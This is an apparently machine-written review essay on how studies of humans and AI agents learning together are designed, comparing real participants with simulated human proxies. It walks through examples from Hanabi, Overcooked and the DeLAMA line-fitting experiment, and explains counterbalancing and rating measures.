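# Real participants and simulated stand-ins in studies of humans and AI agents learning together

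## What is tested when people and AI agents learn together

Research on human-AI collaboration examines how people and AI agents perform on a shared task, and how both change as they work. An AI agent is a program that takes in a situation and chooses what to do next, such as which way to steer, which card to play, or what to answer a customer. To find out whether an agent works well with people, researchers can recruit real participants and record what happens. The participants usually interact with a virtual agent, an on-screen partner such as a figure in a game or a name in a chat window. Alternatively, researchers can write a program that takes the person's place, called a human proxy, and run thousands of games overnight. A proxy costs little, but whether it gives the same answer as people would depends a good deal on what the study tests.

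### Two senses of collaborative learning

"Collaborative learning" covers two different activities. One is pooling knowledge about a task. Suppose four neighbours take the same bus at different hours, and each records how late it runs. By comparing notes, they can make a better timetable than any of them could have made alone, but they learn little about each other. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized and Lifelong-Adaptive Multi-Agent Collaborative Learning*, built a software version of this, in which agents with related tasks share their models' parameters (the numbers that hold what each has learned) but not their raw data.

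The other activity is learning to coordinate with a particular partner. Two friends carrying a sofa down a narrow staircase already know about sofas and stairs, but they have to work out who goes backwards, who calls the turns and how fast the other one likes to walk. Some of what they learn about working together will be useless when one of them carries a sofa with somebody else.

In many real tasks, people have to learn both the task and how their partner behaves. In *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021), participants worked with a virtual robot to free a simulated earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot could lift and break large rocks, while the human player could lift only small ones but could better predict what would fall when a rock was removed. The player had to learn how to clear the pile, and also that the robot might drop a rock on the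 victim's head. The robot was learning too, through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Because each side's behaviour depended on the other's, van Zoelen and colleagues argue that researchers have to study both at once, and that the final team score shows only part of what happened.

In their literature review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025) found that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that the "co" can stand for "collaborative" or "mutual". Van Zoelen and colleagues proposed using "co-adaptation" for a process that takes seconds to hours and may not outlast the session, and "co-learning" for one that takes hours to weeks, has learning as an explicit goal, and leaves behaviour that persists. By these definitions, a half-hour laboratory session tests co-adaptation at most,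 and van Zoelen and colleagues describe their own experiment as co-adaptation.

The distinction matters when a program replaces the human participant. An estimate of how late the bus runs is equally useful whoever made it. In coordination tasks, though, the agent also has to learn about its partner, so if it adapts to a simulated partner with habits people don't have, it learns the wrong way to work with people.

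### Why a good score with a copy can mislead

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In the usual notation, π(a | τ) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* after the history τ of its own observations and actions. J(π₁, π₂) is the score two players can expect together if they follow policies π₁ and π₂.

The common way to train a policy is self-play, in which the agent plays with copies of itself and the training procedure adjusts the policies to maximize J(π₁, π₂). Self-play produced superhuman players in chess and Go, but it has a weakness in cooperative games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this weakness with a game simple enough to work out by hand.

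In the lever game, two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. They get one point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Under self-play, where an agent trains with a copy of itself, an early lucky match on, say, lever four makes both copies more likely to pull lever four again. Soon they always do, and they score a perfect 1.0. A second training run, from a different random start, may settle on lever seven and also score 1.0. If an agent from the first run is then paired with one from the second, they score zero every time. Researchers use the term cross-play for pairing separately trained agents to test whether they can cooperate. Averaged over many runs, cross-play in the lever game gives about 1/10, which is what two strangers would get by guessing.

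On the first pull, a person paired with the lever-four agent is in the same position as the agent from the other run. If the person can see what the partner did, they will probably switch to lever four on the second or third pull. The agent will therefore look like a bad partner in a one-round test and a tolerable one in a ten-round test, although only the person will have learned.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the payoff of one lever to 0.9 and left the other nine at 1. Strangers who try for the full point must choose among nine indistinguishable levers, so they match one time in nine and can expect about 0.11. If both players pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, they get 0.9. Self-play will not settle on that lever, because during training it is the worst of the ten to agree on. To fix this, Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which trains the agent with a partner whose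 interchangeable levers are relabelled at random. Formally, it maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. An arbitrary agreement on lever four then gives no advantage, and the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

This assumes that the levers have no labels. But people can nearly always tell levers apart by position, color or number. These differences can help them coordinate, just as friends who lose each other in New York may manage to meet because some places are more obvious than others. An agent trained without labels can't use such cues, so doing well in cross-play doesn't mean it will do well with people.

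Self-play produces conventions, which Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, define as regularities that give an action meaning beyond its direct effect. Some conventions affect safety. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right when they meet. When robots from separate training runs are paired, they crash half the time.

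The problem is worse in more complex games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own, one self-play method tested by Hu and colleagues averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with its training partner and 2.52 in cross-play. They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 9.15 points with a self-play bot and 15.75 with an other-play bot. The sample is small, and Hu and colleagues call the result preliminary. But the self-play bot that did poorly with people had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. This suggests that a good cross-play score is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people, though a poor score is still a bad sign.

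Researchers therefore try to build simulated partners that follow human conventions. They usually do this by behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) follows the usual pattern of testing agents with other AI agents, then with a cloned human proxy in the cooking game Overcooked, then with real participants, who play one-minute episodes without knowing which method produced their partner. Most such proxies respond to what happens within a game but do not learn from one game to the next. Whether that matters depends on whether the study is about performance or learning.

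### Who is real and who is simulated

A stand-in can replace the person, the machine or both. In *The Oz of Wizard*, Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009) sorted studies of people and robots by which sides were real. They preferred studies in which a real person interacts with a working machine in its intended setting. They also defended studies that pair a working machine with a simulated person, as all studies with human proxies do, against reviewers who looked down on them. They liked studies that simulate both sides least, because errors in either model can go unnoticed.

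In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden human operator does the work of the AI while a real participant believes that a machine is doing it. This lets researchers study how people would behave with a system that doesn't exist yet. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) describes a study in which 21 participants gave spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner. A person with a laptop, who appeared to be an observer, controlled the robot. The method is still in use. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a confederate triggered recorded messages in a robotic voice while participants worked through moral dilemmas, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

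Because the operator is human, researchers can also separate the effect of a machine's ability from the effect of believing that one's partner is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a virtual spacecraft through rings. In twelve teams, the third member was "Alice", an experimenter who knew the task well but was presented as an advanced AI. These teams passed through significantly fewer rings than ten teams made up entirely of participants, whose third member was a novice. Poor skill can hardly explain the difference. Belief may not be the whole explanation either, since the experimenter had trained to behave consistently from trial to trial, which ordinary teammates don't do.

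Some studies also disguise AI agents as people. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), researchers put AI agents into online groups without telling the human members that some of their teammates might be AI.

### What a study can measure

The obvious measure is the task score, such as rings passed, points in a card game or customers' requests completed. It is also the easiest measure to get from a simulated stand-in.

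Measuring speed of improvement requires repeated sessions, which can change a study's conclusion. The gap between all-human teams and teams with Alice was not statistically significant in the first of Qin and colleagues' three sessions, but it was in the second and third, so a study with only one session would have missed it. Their conclusion that all-human teams benefit more from experience goes slightly beyond their data, because neither kind of team improved significantly from session to session.

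Some studies also test how people experience the agent as a partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 participants each play six episodes of Overcooked, one with each AI method. After every episode they rated, from 1 to 5, whether the agent had adapted to them, whether it had got in their way and whether it was frustrating. Such ratings can differ from the team's score. In the spacecraft study, participants came to see Alice as more helpful and trustworthy even though their teams kept doing badly. A cloned card player cannot be frustrated, and although a language model can fill in the questionnaire, it is unclear what its answers would be evidence of.

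Finally, a study may only need to establish which of several agents is best. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports task reward, survey scores and preference rankings separately, and 48 of 66 participants ranked the same agent first out of three. Ranking agents with a proxy is easier than predicting their scores, because if every agent scores five points lower with the proxy than with people, the order is still correct. But the ranking must also hold with real partners, and *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that for cross-play with synthetic partners this is "rarely tested directly". The paper plans a study with 100 participants to test whether its own rankings hold.

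### Four positions on replacing people

Some researchers hold that claims about people require human participants. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) concedes that human studies are difficult but argues that the need for AI that works with people outweighs the difficulty. Some evidence supports this view. In simulated customer service, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderate ones. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) reports too little disagreement, tension and breakdown in simulated groups, though its simulations used GPT-4.1, now an old model.

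Others think proxies trained on records of human behavior can serve as standard partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) call theirs "robust, cheap, and reproducible" in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. Reproducibility is perhaps the best part of the argument, because every entrant to the challenge plays 1,000 games with the same proxies, whereas two laboratories that recruit different people have run different tests.

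A third group uses language models because they can simulate a user who converses with the agent as a customer or colleague would, without needing a large archive of games to copy. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticises the practice but grants that real interaction at the scale of a benchmark is "expensive and slow". *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues more modestly for simulated teams as a step between testing an agent alone and testing it with people. Researchers can hold the task and the collaborators constant, change how the team organises its work, and take only the promising arrangements to a human study.

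The remaining position is that researchers may use simulation if they check it against a human sample. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares six simulators with 351 real sessions on the overall pattern of behaviour and on whether each simulated user keeps to the goals of the person it represents. *Wrong Together* (2026) adds that any correction applied to simulated results also needs checking against human evidence. This position is stricter than the rule Steinfeld and colleagues proposed in 2009. They would allow a simplified model of a person when human trials are dangerous or impractical and no precise model is available, as when a robot hand that could break fingers has to shake hands thousands of times. In such cases, researchers cannot get the human sample that the stricter position requires.

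## One experiment in full: people and machines fitting lines to shared data

Tang and colleagues put real participants, virtual agents and human proxies into a single system to test DeLAMA, an algorithm that lets agents pool what they know without sharing raw data. Most of their 2024 paper is about machines alone, which fit curves, classify images and map rooms. In the last experiment, they gave people the same kind of work as the agents. They wanted to know whether the algorithm does as well as people do. DeLAMA links agents that already have similar answers, so they also checked whether people prefer to work with those whose answers resemble their own.

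Each player tries to find the straight line behind a set of scattered points. Players get new points from their hidden line each round, but they don't all have the same line, and they don't know who shares theirs. Accurate information from a player with a different line can therefore make their estimates worse.

### From the login page to the leaderboard

The system's front layer is a web page that shows the lines drawn by real users and virtual agents side by side, with the virtual agents representing the machines. The back layer consists of the DeLAMA agents, which exchange numbers and so do not need a visual display. To connect the two layers, Tang and colleagues added "proxy machines", which mimic human behaviour and represent the users among the DeLAMA agents.

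A participant reads a user guide on the login page and types in a name. The participant then sees a plot of scattered points and draws a line through them by eye. The software converts the line into two numbers, its slope and its intercept (the height at which it crosses the vertical axis). The participant then sees the other players' lines, rates each player from 0 to 5, and decides whether to redraw their own line. After submitting it, they learn how large their error was. Later rounds show new points from the same hidden line, and participants have to remember the old ones. A final page shows all their past lines, the true line and a leaderboard.

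It is unclear what the proxy machines do. At the least, when a participant draws a line with slope 2 and intercept 1, a program has to pass those two numbers to the algorithm. A program that did only this would be an adapter, and nobody would need to check whether it behaves like a person. But "mimic" suggests something more, perhaps a program that predicts how the participant will revise the line or how closely they will attend to each of the others. Such a program would be a full human proxy, and any mistake it made would reach the other agents in the next exchange. Tang and colleagues do not explain how they built the proxy machines, what data they used, or whether they compared the results with what people did, as researchers who train proxies on human records can do.

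### How similar agents pull each other's estimates together

Each DeLAMA agent first fits a model to its own data, old and new. It keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of the points themselves. The agents then send one another their parameters, and the algorithm sets the strength of the link between each pair. In simplified notation, the weight of the link between agents *i* and *j* is

w_ij = max(0, c − k · d_ij),

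where d_ij is the squared distance between their parameters, k sets how quickly the link weakens with distance, and c takes whatever value makes all the weights add up to a fixed total.

Suppose three agents are each estimating a single number, and their own data give them 2, 3 and 6. The squared distances are 1 (between 2 and 3), 9 (between 3 and 6) and 16 (between 2 and 6). If k is 0.1 and the three weights must add up to 1, c is 1 and the weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The agents at 2 and 3 now work closely together. The agent at 6 has a weak link with the agent at 3 and none with the agent at 2.

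Linked agents then adjust their estimates. For a single parameter θ, the update rule is

new θ_i = (b_i + 4λ₂ Σ w_ij θ_j) / (A_i + 2λ₁ + 4λ₂ Σ w_ij).

A_i measures how strongly the agent's own data constrain its estimate, and b_i / A_i is the estimate from those data alone. λ₁ discourages large parameters, and λ₂ sets how strongly collaborators influence the agent. Suppose an agent has A = 1 and b = 2, so its own data give an estimate of 2. Let λ₁ be 0 and λ₂ be 0.25, and suppose the agent has one collaborator, with a link of weight 1, whose estimate stays at 4. The rule gives (2 + 4) / (1 + 1) = 3, so the agent moves halfway to its collaborator's estimate. If A were 3 and b were 6, the agent's data would still give an estimate of 2 but would constrain it more strongly, so the agent would move only to (6 + 4) / (3 + 1) = 2.5.

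In the real algorithm, the collaborator also updates its value. If the collaborator's own data give A = 1 and b = 4, repeated updates bring the two values closer together, to about 2.67 and 3.33.

Neither formula measures whether a collaborator is right. Tang and colleagues tune the constants on training tasks with known answers, but after that the links depend only on distance. A doesn't measure accuracy either. When an agent fits a straight line by minimising squared error, A depends on where the points lie along the horizontal axis, not on the noise in their heights. Linking by distance can still work well, because two agents with similar estimates probably have the same hidden line and should pool what they know. The ratings were supposed to show whether people also treat similarity as a clue to who will be useful, and for the same reason.

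### People against the algorithm

Tang and colleagues set up games with four agents, three rounds and two hidden lines, so there were two possible groups of collaborators. They ran the games with high-, medium- and low-quality data. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between a player's line and the true one, so a lower number is better.

| Data quality | Players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
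|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | People | 268.99 | 8.47 | 0.705 |
| Low | DeLAMA | 246.92 | 4.12 | 0.653 |
| Medium | People | 20.85 | 1.22 | 0.086 |
| Medium | DeLAMA | 22.90 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| High | People | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| High | DeLAMA | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

They conclude that DeLAMA outperforms human collaboration across levels of data quality, and it did so in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was the first round with medium data, where people had an error of 20.85 and the algorithm had 22.90. DeLAMA's largest relative advantage came in the third round with high-quality data, when its error was about 41% of people's. In the second round, its error was about half of theirs with both low and medium data.

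It is hard to know how seriously to take any of these differences, because squaring the errors gives a few very bad lines enormous weight. In the machine-only curve-fitting experiments, the horizontal axis ran from −5 to 5. If it did here too, a line with the right intercept and a slope wrong by 5 has a mean squared error of about 208, while one with a slope wrong by 0.1 has an error of only about 0.08. If one player in ten got the slope wrong by 5 and the other nine were perfect, the average would be 20.8, almost exactly what people scored in the first round with medium-quality data. One more bad line could therefore easily have reversed the one comparison that people won, and the first-round comparison that DeLAMA won with low-quality data is no more reliable.

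Tang and colleagues give only averages, with no measure of spread. Their account of the experiment also omits the number of participants, so the averages in the human rows could come from a few people or from hundreds.

It is also unclear who the participants played with. Tang and colleagues write that each human participant represents one agent, which suggests that four people played together. For the ratings, however, they describe replacing one DeLAMA agent with a person, which leaves three machines. If they also used that arrangement for the scores in the table, the participants could have borrowed from the algorithm they were being compared with, and the comparison would understate DeLAMA's lead.

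People and the algorithm had different tasks. People estimated the line by eye, relied on memory for earlier points and drew the result on a screen. The algorithm had exact coordinates and a summary that did not degrade over time. With high-quality data, people's error rose from 0.018 in the second round to 0.027 in the third. This could mean that they collaborated badly, but an unsteady hand on the mouse could also account for it. If all of the error was in the slope, and the axis ran from −5 to 5, the slope was off by about 0.05 in the second round and about 0.06 in the third.

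Researchers could compare people and DeLAMA as collaborators by giving the algorithm the lines that people drew before they saw anyone else's. DeLAMA would then start from the same mistakes as the people, so any difference in the revised lines would come from how people and the algorithm used the other participants' lines.

The table also has no row for people working alone. Errors fell steeply over the three rounds, but players were also getting more data points, so they might have improved nearly as much without seeing anybody else's line. Tang and colleagues ran this check on machines. In a curve-fitting task with six agents, switching off collaboration raised the first-round error from 2.34 to 5.08. By the tenth round, collaboration made little difference, with errors of 0.0785 alone and 0.0719 together. Collaboration helped most when each agent had seen little data. The same may be true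 of people, but the human experiment cannot show it.

### Why people gave distant partners low ratings

To find out how people choose collaborators, Tang and colleagues compared each rating, from 0 to 5, with the distance between the parameters of the person's line and those of the rated agent's line. People gave lower ratings to agents whose lines were further from their own. The researchers take this to verify their assumption that people tend to collaborate with similar partners. They describe the correlation as negative but don't give its value in the text. They also found that people with poorer data had trouble telling which collaborators were useful, and they acknowledge that similarity does not fully explain how people choose.

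A participant whose points rise with a slope of about 2 might see three other lines, with slopes of 1.9, 2.1 and −3, and rate the last one zero. Perhaps they prefer partners who agree with them. They may have noticed that a falling line misses nearly all of their own points. Or they may have worked out that this player has the other hidden line, so the player's answer may be right for that line but no help with their own. Under all three explanations, ratings would fall as a partner's line gets further from the participant's own. The design makes the explanations especially hard to separate because, with two hidden lines, the partners whose lines are far away will often be no help.

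Someone who cares only about accuracy may have good reason to trust advisers who agree with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, heard a virtual adviser's opinion, and then answered again. Some advisers were right 80% of the time and others 60%. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the adviser's. They will agree with the better adviser on 62% of trials (0.7 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.3 × 0.2 when both are wrong) and with the worse one on 54%. Agreement therefore identifies the better adviser even if nobody reveals the correct answer.

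In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, with 46 participants, those who got no feedback on individual trials were still more influenced by the accurate advisers. Agreement is a poorer guide to an adviser's accuracy when people make the same mistakes as their advisers, since each shared mistake looks like confirmation. When Pescetelli and Yeung made the advice no longer independent of participants' judgments, trust without feedback became distorted in the way this predicts.

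They also argue that people give disagreement more weight when they are confident in their own answer. This fits fairly well with the DeLAMA result, in which participants discriminated less between partners when the data were poor. A participant can see how far apart two drawn lines are whether the points behind them are clean or noisy, so if people just liked similar partners, poor data shouldn't have made it much harder to choose. But if they were judging who was right, poor data would leave them less sure of their own line and so less sure that a distant partner was wrong. The result is therefore some evidence that participants were judging accuracy, but it is not decisive, because noisy points also change how far apart the lines are.

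Tang and colleagues' measure of distance raises further problems. They do not say whether they used the line a person drew before seeing the others or the revised one. If they used the revised line, some of the correlation is automatic, because people will move their lines towards those of partners they think highly of. The measure also treats a difference of 1 in slope as equal to a difference of 1 in intercept. On an axis from −5 to 5, the difference in slope produces an average squared gap between the lines more than eight times as large, so people judging by eye would hardly see the two as equal. Finally, the page where participants revised their lines also showed the scores each agent gave. If participants saw the machines' scores before entering their own, they may have copied them. Copying could produce some of the correlation, because a DeLAMA agent's links follow distance by design.

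### What would tell similarity from accuracy

Tang and colleagues modelled their curve-fitting task on two experiments whose much fuller design suggests what to add. For *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) recruited 719 people for one experiment and 702 for the other, and randomly assigned them to groups of 12. Participants estimated the correlation in a scatter plot in each of 20 rounds, for prizes that depended on their performance. Some saw clearer plots than others, without knowing it, and after ten rounds the researchers reshuffled who got the clearer ones.

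In the first experiment, some participants worked alone, some saw the answers of three fixed neighbours, and some could choose up to three people to follow. Those who could choose had 17% lower individual error than those with fixed neighbours. In the second experiment, everyone in a network could choose whom to follow, but Almaatouq and colleagues varied what participants learned about performance. When participants saw everybody's scores, the correlation between a person's accuracy and their number of followers was 0.62. It was 0.3 when they saw only their own score, and 0.2 when they saw no scores.

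So people do seek out accurate partners if they can identify them. DeLAMA's participants learned their own error after each round but, judging by the description, saw how the others had done only on the final leaderboard. That is closest to the condition with a correlation of 0.3, in which people largely have to guess who is good and agreement is one of the few clues they have. An important difference is that everyone in a group run by Almaatouq and colleagues was estimating the same correlation in any given round, so a good partner for one person was a good partner for all. With two hidden lines, a good partner for one person is not necessarily good for another.

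A better test would use virtual partners whose answers the researchers control. Suppose the true slope is 3, but a participant sees misleading points and draws a line with slope 2. The software then shows them lines from two partners, one with slope 3 and one with slope 1, both with the participant's own intercept. The two lines are equally far from the participant's, but only one has the true slope. Half the participants also see how accurate each partner was in earlier rounds. If people rate partners by similarity, both partners should get about the same score whether or not these records are visible. If people value accuracy, those who see the records should favour the partner with slope 3. The participants without records are needed to check that people can't tell which partner is right from the lines alone.

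Even then, people might be using similarity to work out who shares their hidden line. Researchers could test this by telling some participants which partners share it. If people use similarity mainly as a clue, distance should matter much less to those who are told. If those participants still give low ratings to a distant partner who shares their line and has an excellent record, a preference for similar partners is the more likely explanation.

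A participant also loses nothing by rating someone a 5 and then ignoring their answers. Almaatouq and colleagues measured how much people used the answers they saw. Their "weight on self" is (u₂ − m) / (u₁ − m), where u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ is the final one and m is the average first estimate of the people they could see. It is 1 for someone who ignores the others and 0 for someone who adopts their average. A person who starts at 2, sees a partner at 4 and finishes at 3 has a weight on self of 0.5.

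The agent in the earlier example made this same move, and with firmer data its weight on self was 0.75. Researchers could therefore measure people, DeLAMA and the proxy machines on the same scale, and see whether they stay close to their own lines in the same situations. If people typically moved a quarter of the way towards a partner's line and their proxies moved halfway, the other agents would be learning from lines that no participant had drawn.

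## The case for real participants, and how their studies are run

Researchers have to watch people to find out how far they move towards a partner's strategy, and the same is true of much else about teamwork. A person who starts working with an AI agent already has ideas, from other games and other people, about how a partner should behave. They misread some of what the agent does. They also get annoyed, and annoyed people stop trying. By the end they have an opinion about whether they would want to work with the agent again, and outside the laboratory that opinion may decide whether anyone uses it. The score doesn't measure any of this. A human proxy might reproduce some of it, but its designers would have to study people first to know what to reproduce.

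This argument matters partly because people sometimes prefer partners other than the ones they score best with. Researchers therefore can't rely on scores measured with a proxy to infer people's preferences.

### When people dislike a partner they score well with

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played the card game Hanabi with two bots, three games with each, without knowing which was which. One bot, SmartBot, follows rules that a programmer wrote. The other was an other-play agent, of the kind Hu and colleagues designed to coordinate with strangers. The researchers expected the other-play agent to score higher and participants to prefer it as a partner.

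Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but in the final questionnaire participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. They were divided on only one of the eight questions, which asked about mental workload.

The study didn't detect a difference between the two bots, but a sample of 29 is too small to show that they were equally good. Some individual cases are more informative. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the other-play agent, and all three then chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. This person played with the other-play agent first, so practice can't explain the higher score. Another of the three played with SmartBot first, so they weren't all choosing the bot they had played with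 last.

The comments suggest why. A Hanabi player can use a hint to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Hints are scarce, so people look for a reason behind each one. Some other-play agents use a colour hint to mean that they will discard their fifth card, which no human partner would guess. One participant complained of giving the bot information "and he just throws it away". Some people gave up on working with the other-play agent, which made the game less effort. A low workload rating, which would normally count in an agent's favour, was therefore often a sign of frustration.

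The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the ten novices did. Experienced players have more expectations about how a partner will play, so a strange partner can violate more of them. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of SmartBot.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which 241 people each played with two of eight bots. The correlation between the team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out a bot that moved at random. At 0.20, scores account for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. This supports the earlier finding that a good score doesn't necessarily make a partner popular. But SmartBot and the other-play agent were rated about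 equally here, and some other learned agents were among the most popular, so the 2021 result doesn't show that people dislike learned partners in general. The later sample may have included fewer experienced players, the group that objected to the other-play agent in 2021.

Another result from the 2025 experiment gives simulation some support, but most of that support depends on the random bot. The bots' average scores with copies of themselves had a correlation of 0.45 with people's ratings, compared with 0.35 for their scores with those people. Without the random bot, the self-play correlation fell to 0.17, and scores with unrelated bots had no significant correlation with ratings. The researchers also needed people's ratings to find out which machine measurements predict them.

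They also gave participants a button to press whenever the partner's last move seemed "questionable". Of the presses that followed a card played by the bot, 43% were for cards the bot should have known it couldn't play. People notice such blunders even though they are rare and hardly change the average score.

The same thing happens in Overcooked. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) compared an agent trained with a population of other learning agents to one trained with a behavioural clone of human players. The number of soups people delivered with each did not differ significantly, but participants preferred the agent trained with the clone (p = 0.003). In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found that people scored higher with a cloned agent than with one called HSP (an average of 51.0 points against 40.5) but rated the clone lower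 for collaboration (2.0 against 2.7) and adaptivity (1.8 against 2.2).

### Recruiting people and teaching them the game

Strouse and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 20 studies and had a 95% approval rate, which should keep out most people who click through without reading. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent called COLE with students recruited from a university in Shanghai.

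Critics object that such pools are narrow, and the Hanabi results show that this can affect a study's findings. A laboratory that recruited only novices in 2021 might have concluded that people had no preference between the bots. Researchers can partly answer the objection by recording participants' experience with the game and limiting their claims accordingly. Of the 130 students whose data Li and colleagues analysed, 70 had never played the commercial Overcooked game and only seven considered themselves experts, so the results are mostly about beginners. Recruiting more students from the same university would make the averages more precise but would not broaden the sample.

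Before starting, participants read a statement of the study's purpose, procedure, risks and payment, and agree to take part. An ethics committee has usually reviewed the plan. The statement protects participants, but it also affects the results, because they learn from it what kind of partner they have. In the spacecraft study by Qin and colleagues, teams that believed their third member was an AI performed worse than ordinary teams. If only some participants learn that their partner is a machine, the researchers may mistake the effect of that belief for the effect of the agent.

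Participants then complete a tutorial. Strouse and colleagues showed them a series of instruction screens, then had them make a soup alone by putting three tomatoes in a pot, waiting for them to cook, fetching a dish, filling it and delivering it. Without this practice, people would spend the first scored game looking for the right keys, and might blame their partner for the result. Practising alone also keeps them from getting used to one partner's habits. Li and colleagues had students practise with a behavioural clone, which prepares them for a crowded kitchen but may also set the standard by which they judge later partners. In the 2025 Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues tested whether people understood the rules, turned away those who made too many mistakes, and excluded the first of the four games with each bot from the analysis.

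In the students' version of Overcooked, the arrow keys move the chef and the space bar picks things up or puts them down. The browser sends each key press to a server, which works out the agent's move, updates the kitchen and sends back the new picture. The game advances whether or not the player presses a key. Strouse and colleagues ran it at five steps per second, and Li and colleagues at nearly seven.

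Playing in real time shows whether two players can get past each other in a corridor, which a turn-based game can't test. But it also makes people who are slow at the controls look like poor teammates. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues preferred partners who would accept tomatoes and plates, because the participant moved more slowly than they did. Hanabi lets people think between moves, so it is a better test of how they interpret a partner. But it is also slow. In 2021, a session with six scored games took 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

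The person and the agent may not see the same thing. Strouse and colleagues gave their agents a view of seven by seven squares centred on themselves, because the agents learned better that way. People found this view disorienting, so they saw the whole kitchen from above. This was sensible, but the agent may seem to ignore something that the person can see and it cannot.

The screen should not reveal which agent uses the researchers' own method, since participants may try to please them. Li and colleagues identified the agents only by the colour of the chef's hat and asked the students to rate them by colour. In the Hanabi studies, the bots were identified only as the first and the second. Wang and colleagues ran their study double-blind, so the people running it couldn't reveal this either. One person in the study by Strouse and colleagues remembered "the one in pink" as the fastest. Colours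 can carry associations, so it would be best to assign them at random for each participant.

### How practice can pass for a better partner

In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second (p = 0.009), probably because people were learning. Now suppose a study compares two equally good bots, A and B, and people average 12 points in their first set of games and 17 in their second. If everyone plays with A first, B will appear to be five points better. Recruiting more people won't correct this error and will make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

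Let *a* and *b* be people's average scores with bots A and B without practice, and *p* the gain from practice. If everyone starts with A, the measured difference is (b + p) − a. If everyone starts with B, it is b − (a + p). If half the participants follow each order, the two differences average to b − a, and practice cancels out. Siu and colleagues used this method, called counterbalancing. Twenty-nine people can't split evenly, but with 15 starting with A and 14 with B, a practice gain of five points produces an error of only 5/29, or about 0.17 points. If the researchers tossed a coin for each person and happened to get 19 and 10, the error would be about 1.6 points.

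Counterbalancing also cancels fatigue if both bots are equally tiring, but it fails when one bot teaches better than the other. Suppose people who start with A gain six points in their next set because A's play makes the game easy to understand, while people who start with B gain only two. The average difference is then ((b + 6 − a) + (b − a − 2)) / 2, which is b − a + 2. This overstates B's score relative to A's by two points because people learned more from A. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first set of games, before anyone has met a second partner, but they then lose half their data.

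That check is a between-subject comparison, in which different people play with different agents. In a within-subject comparison, the same people play with all of them. Suppose one person scores 8 with agent A and 10 with agent B, and another scores 18 and 20. Both do two points better with B, but if the weaker player had played only with B and the stronger only with A, A would have looked eight points better. Researchers therefore usually prefer within-subject comparisons, as long as they vary the order in which people play with the agents.

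Studies don't need to vary the order of everything. In the COLE study, all the students played in five kitchens in the same sequence, from a cramped but easy one to a large circuit, but which agent they played with first in each kitchen was random. This makes it fair to compare the agents within a kitchen. Because the kitchen order was fixed, though, the study can't show whether students played differently in the last kitchen because of its layout or because they had already played eight games, so Li and colleagues avoid comparing scores across kitchens.

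### Paying for effort and asking for opinions

Critics may doubt that people pretending to be chefs, with no real customers to serve, reveal much about work. This objection isn't very strong for movement, since two players who block each other in a corridor really are stuck. It is more serious for participants' opinions of their partners. After the study by Strouse and colleagues, one person wrote, "I never laughed so much in my life", and called all the partners fun to play with, but someone who worked eight hours a day with a partner who kept getting in the way might enjoy it less.

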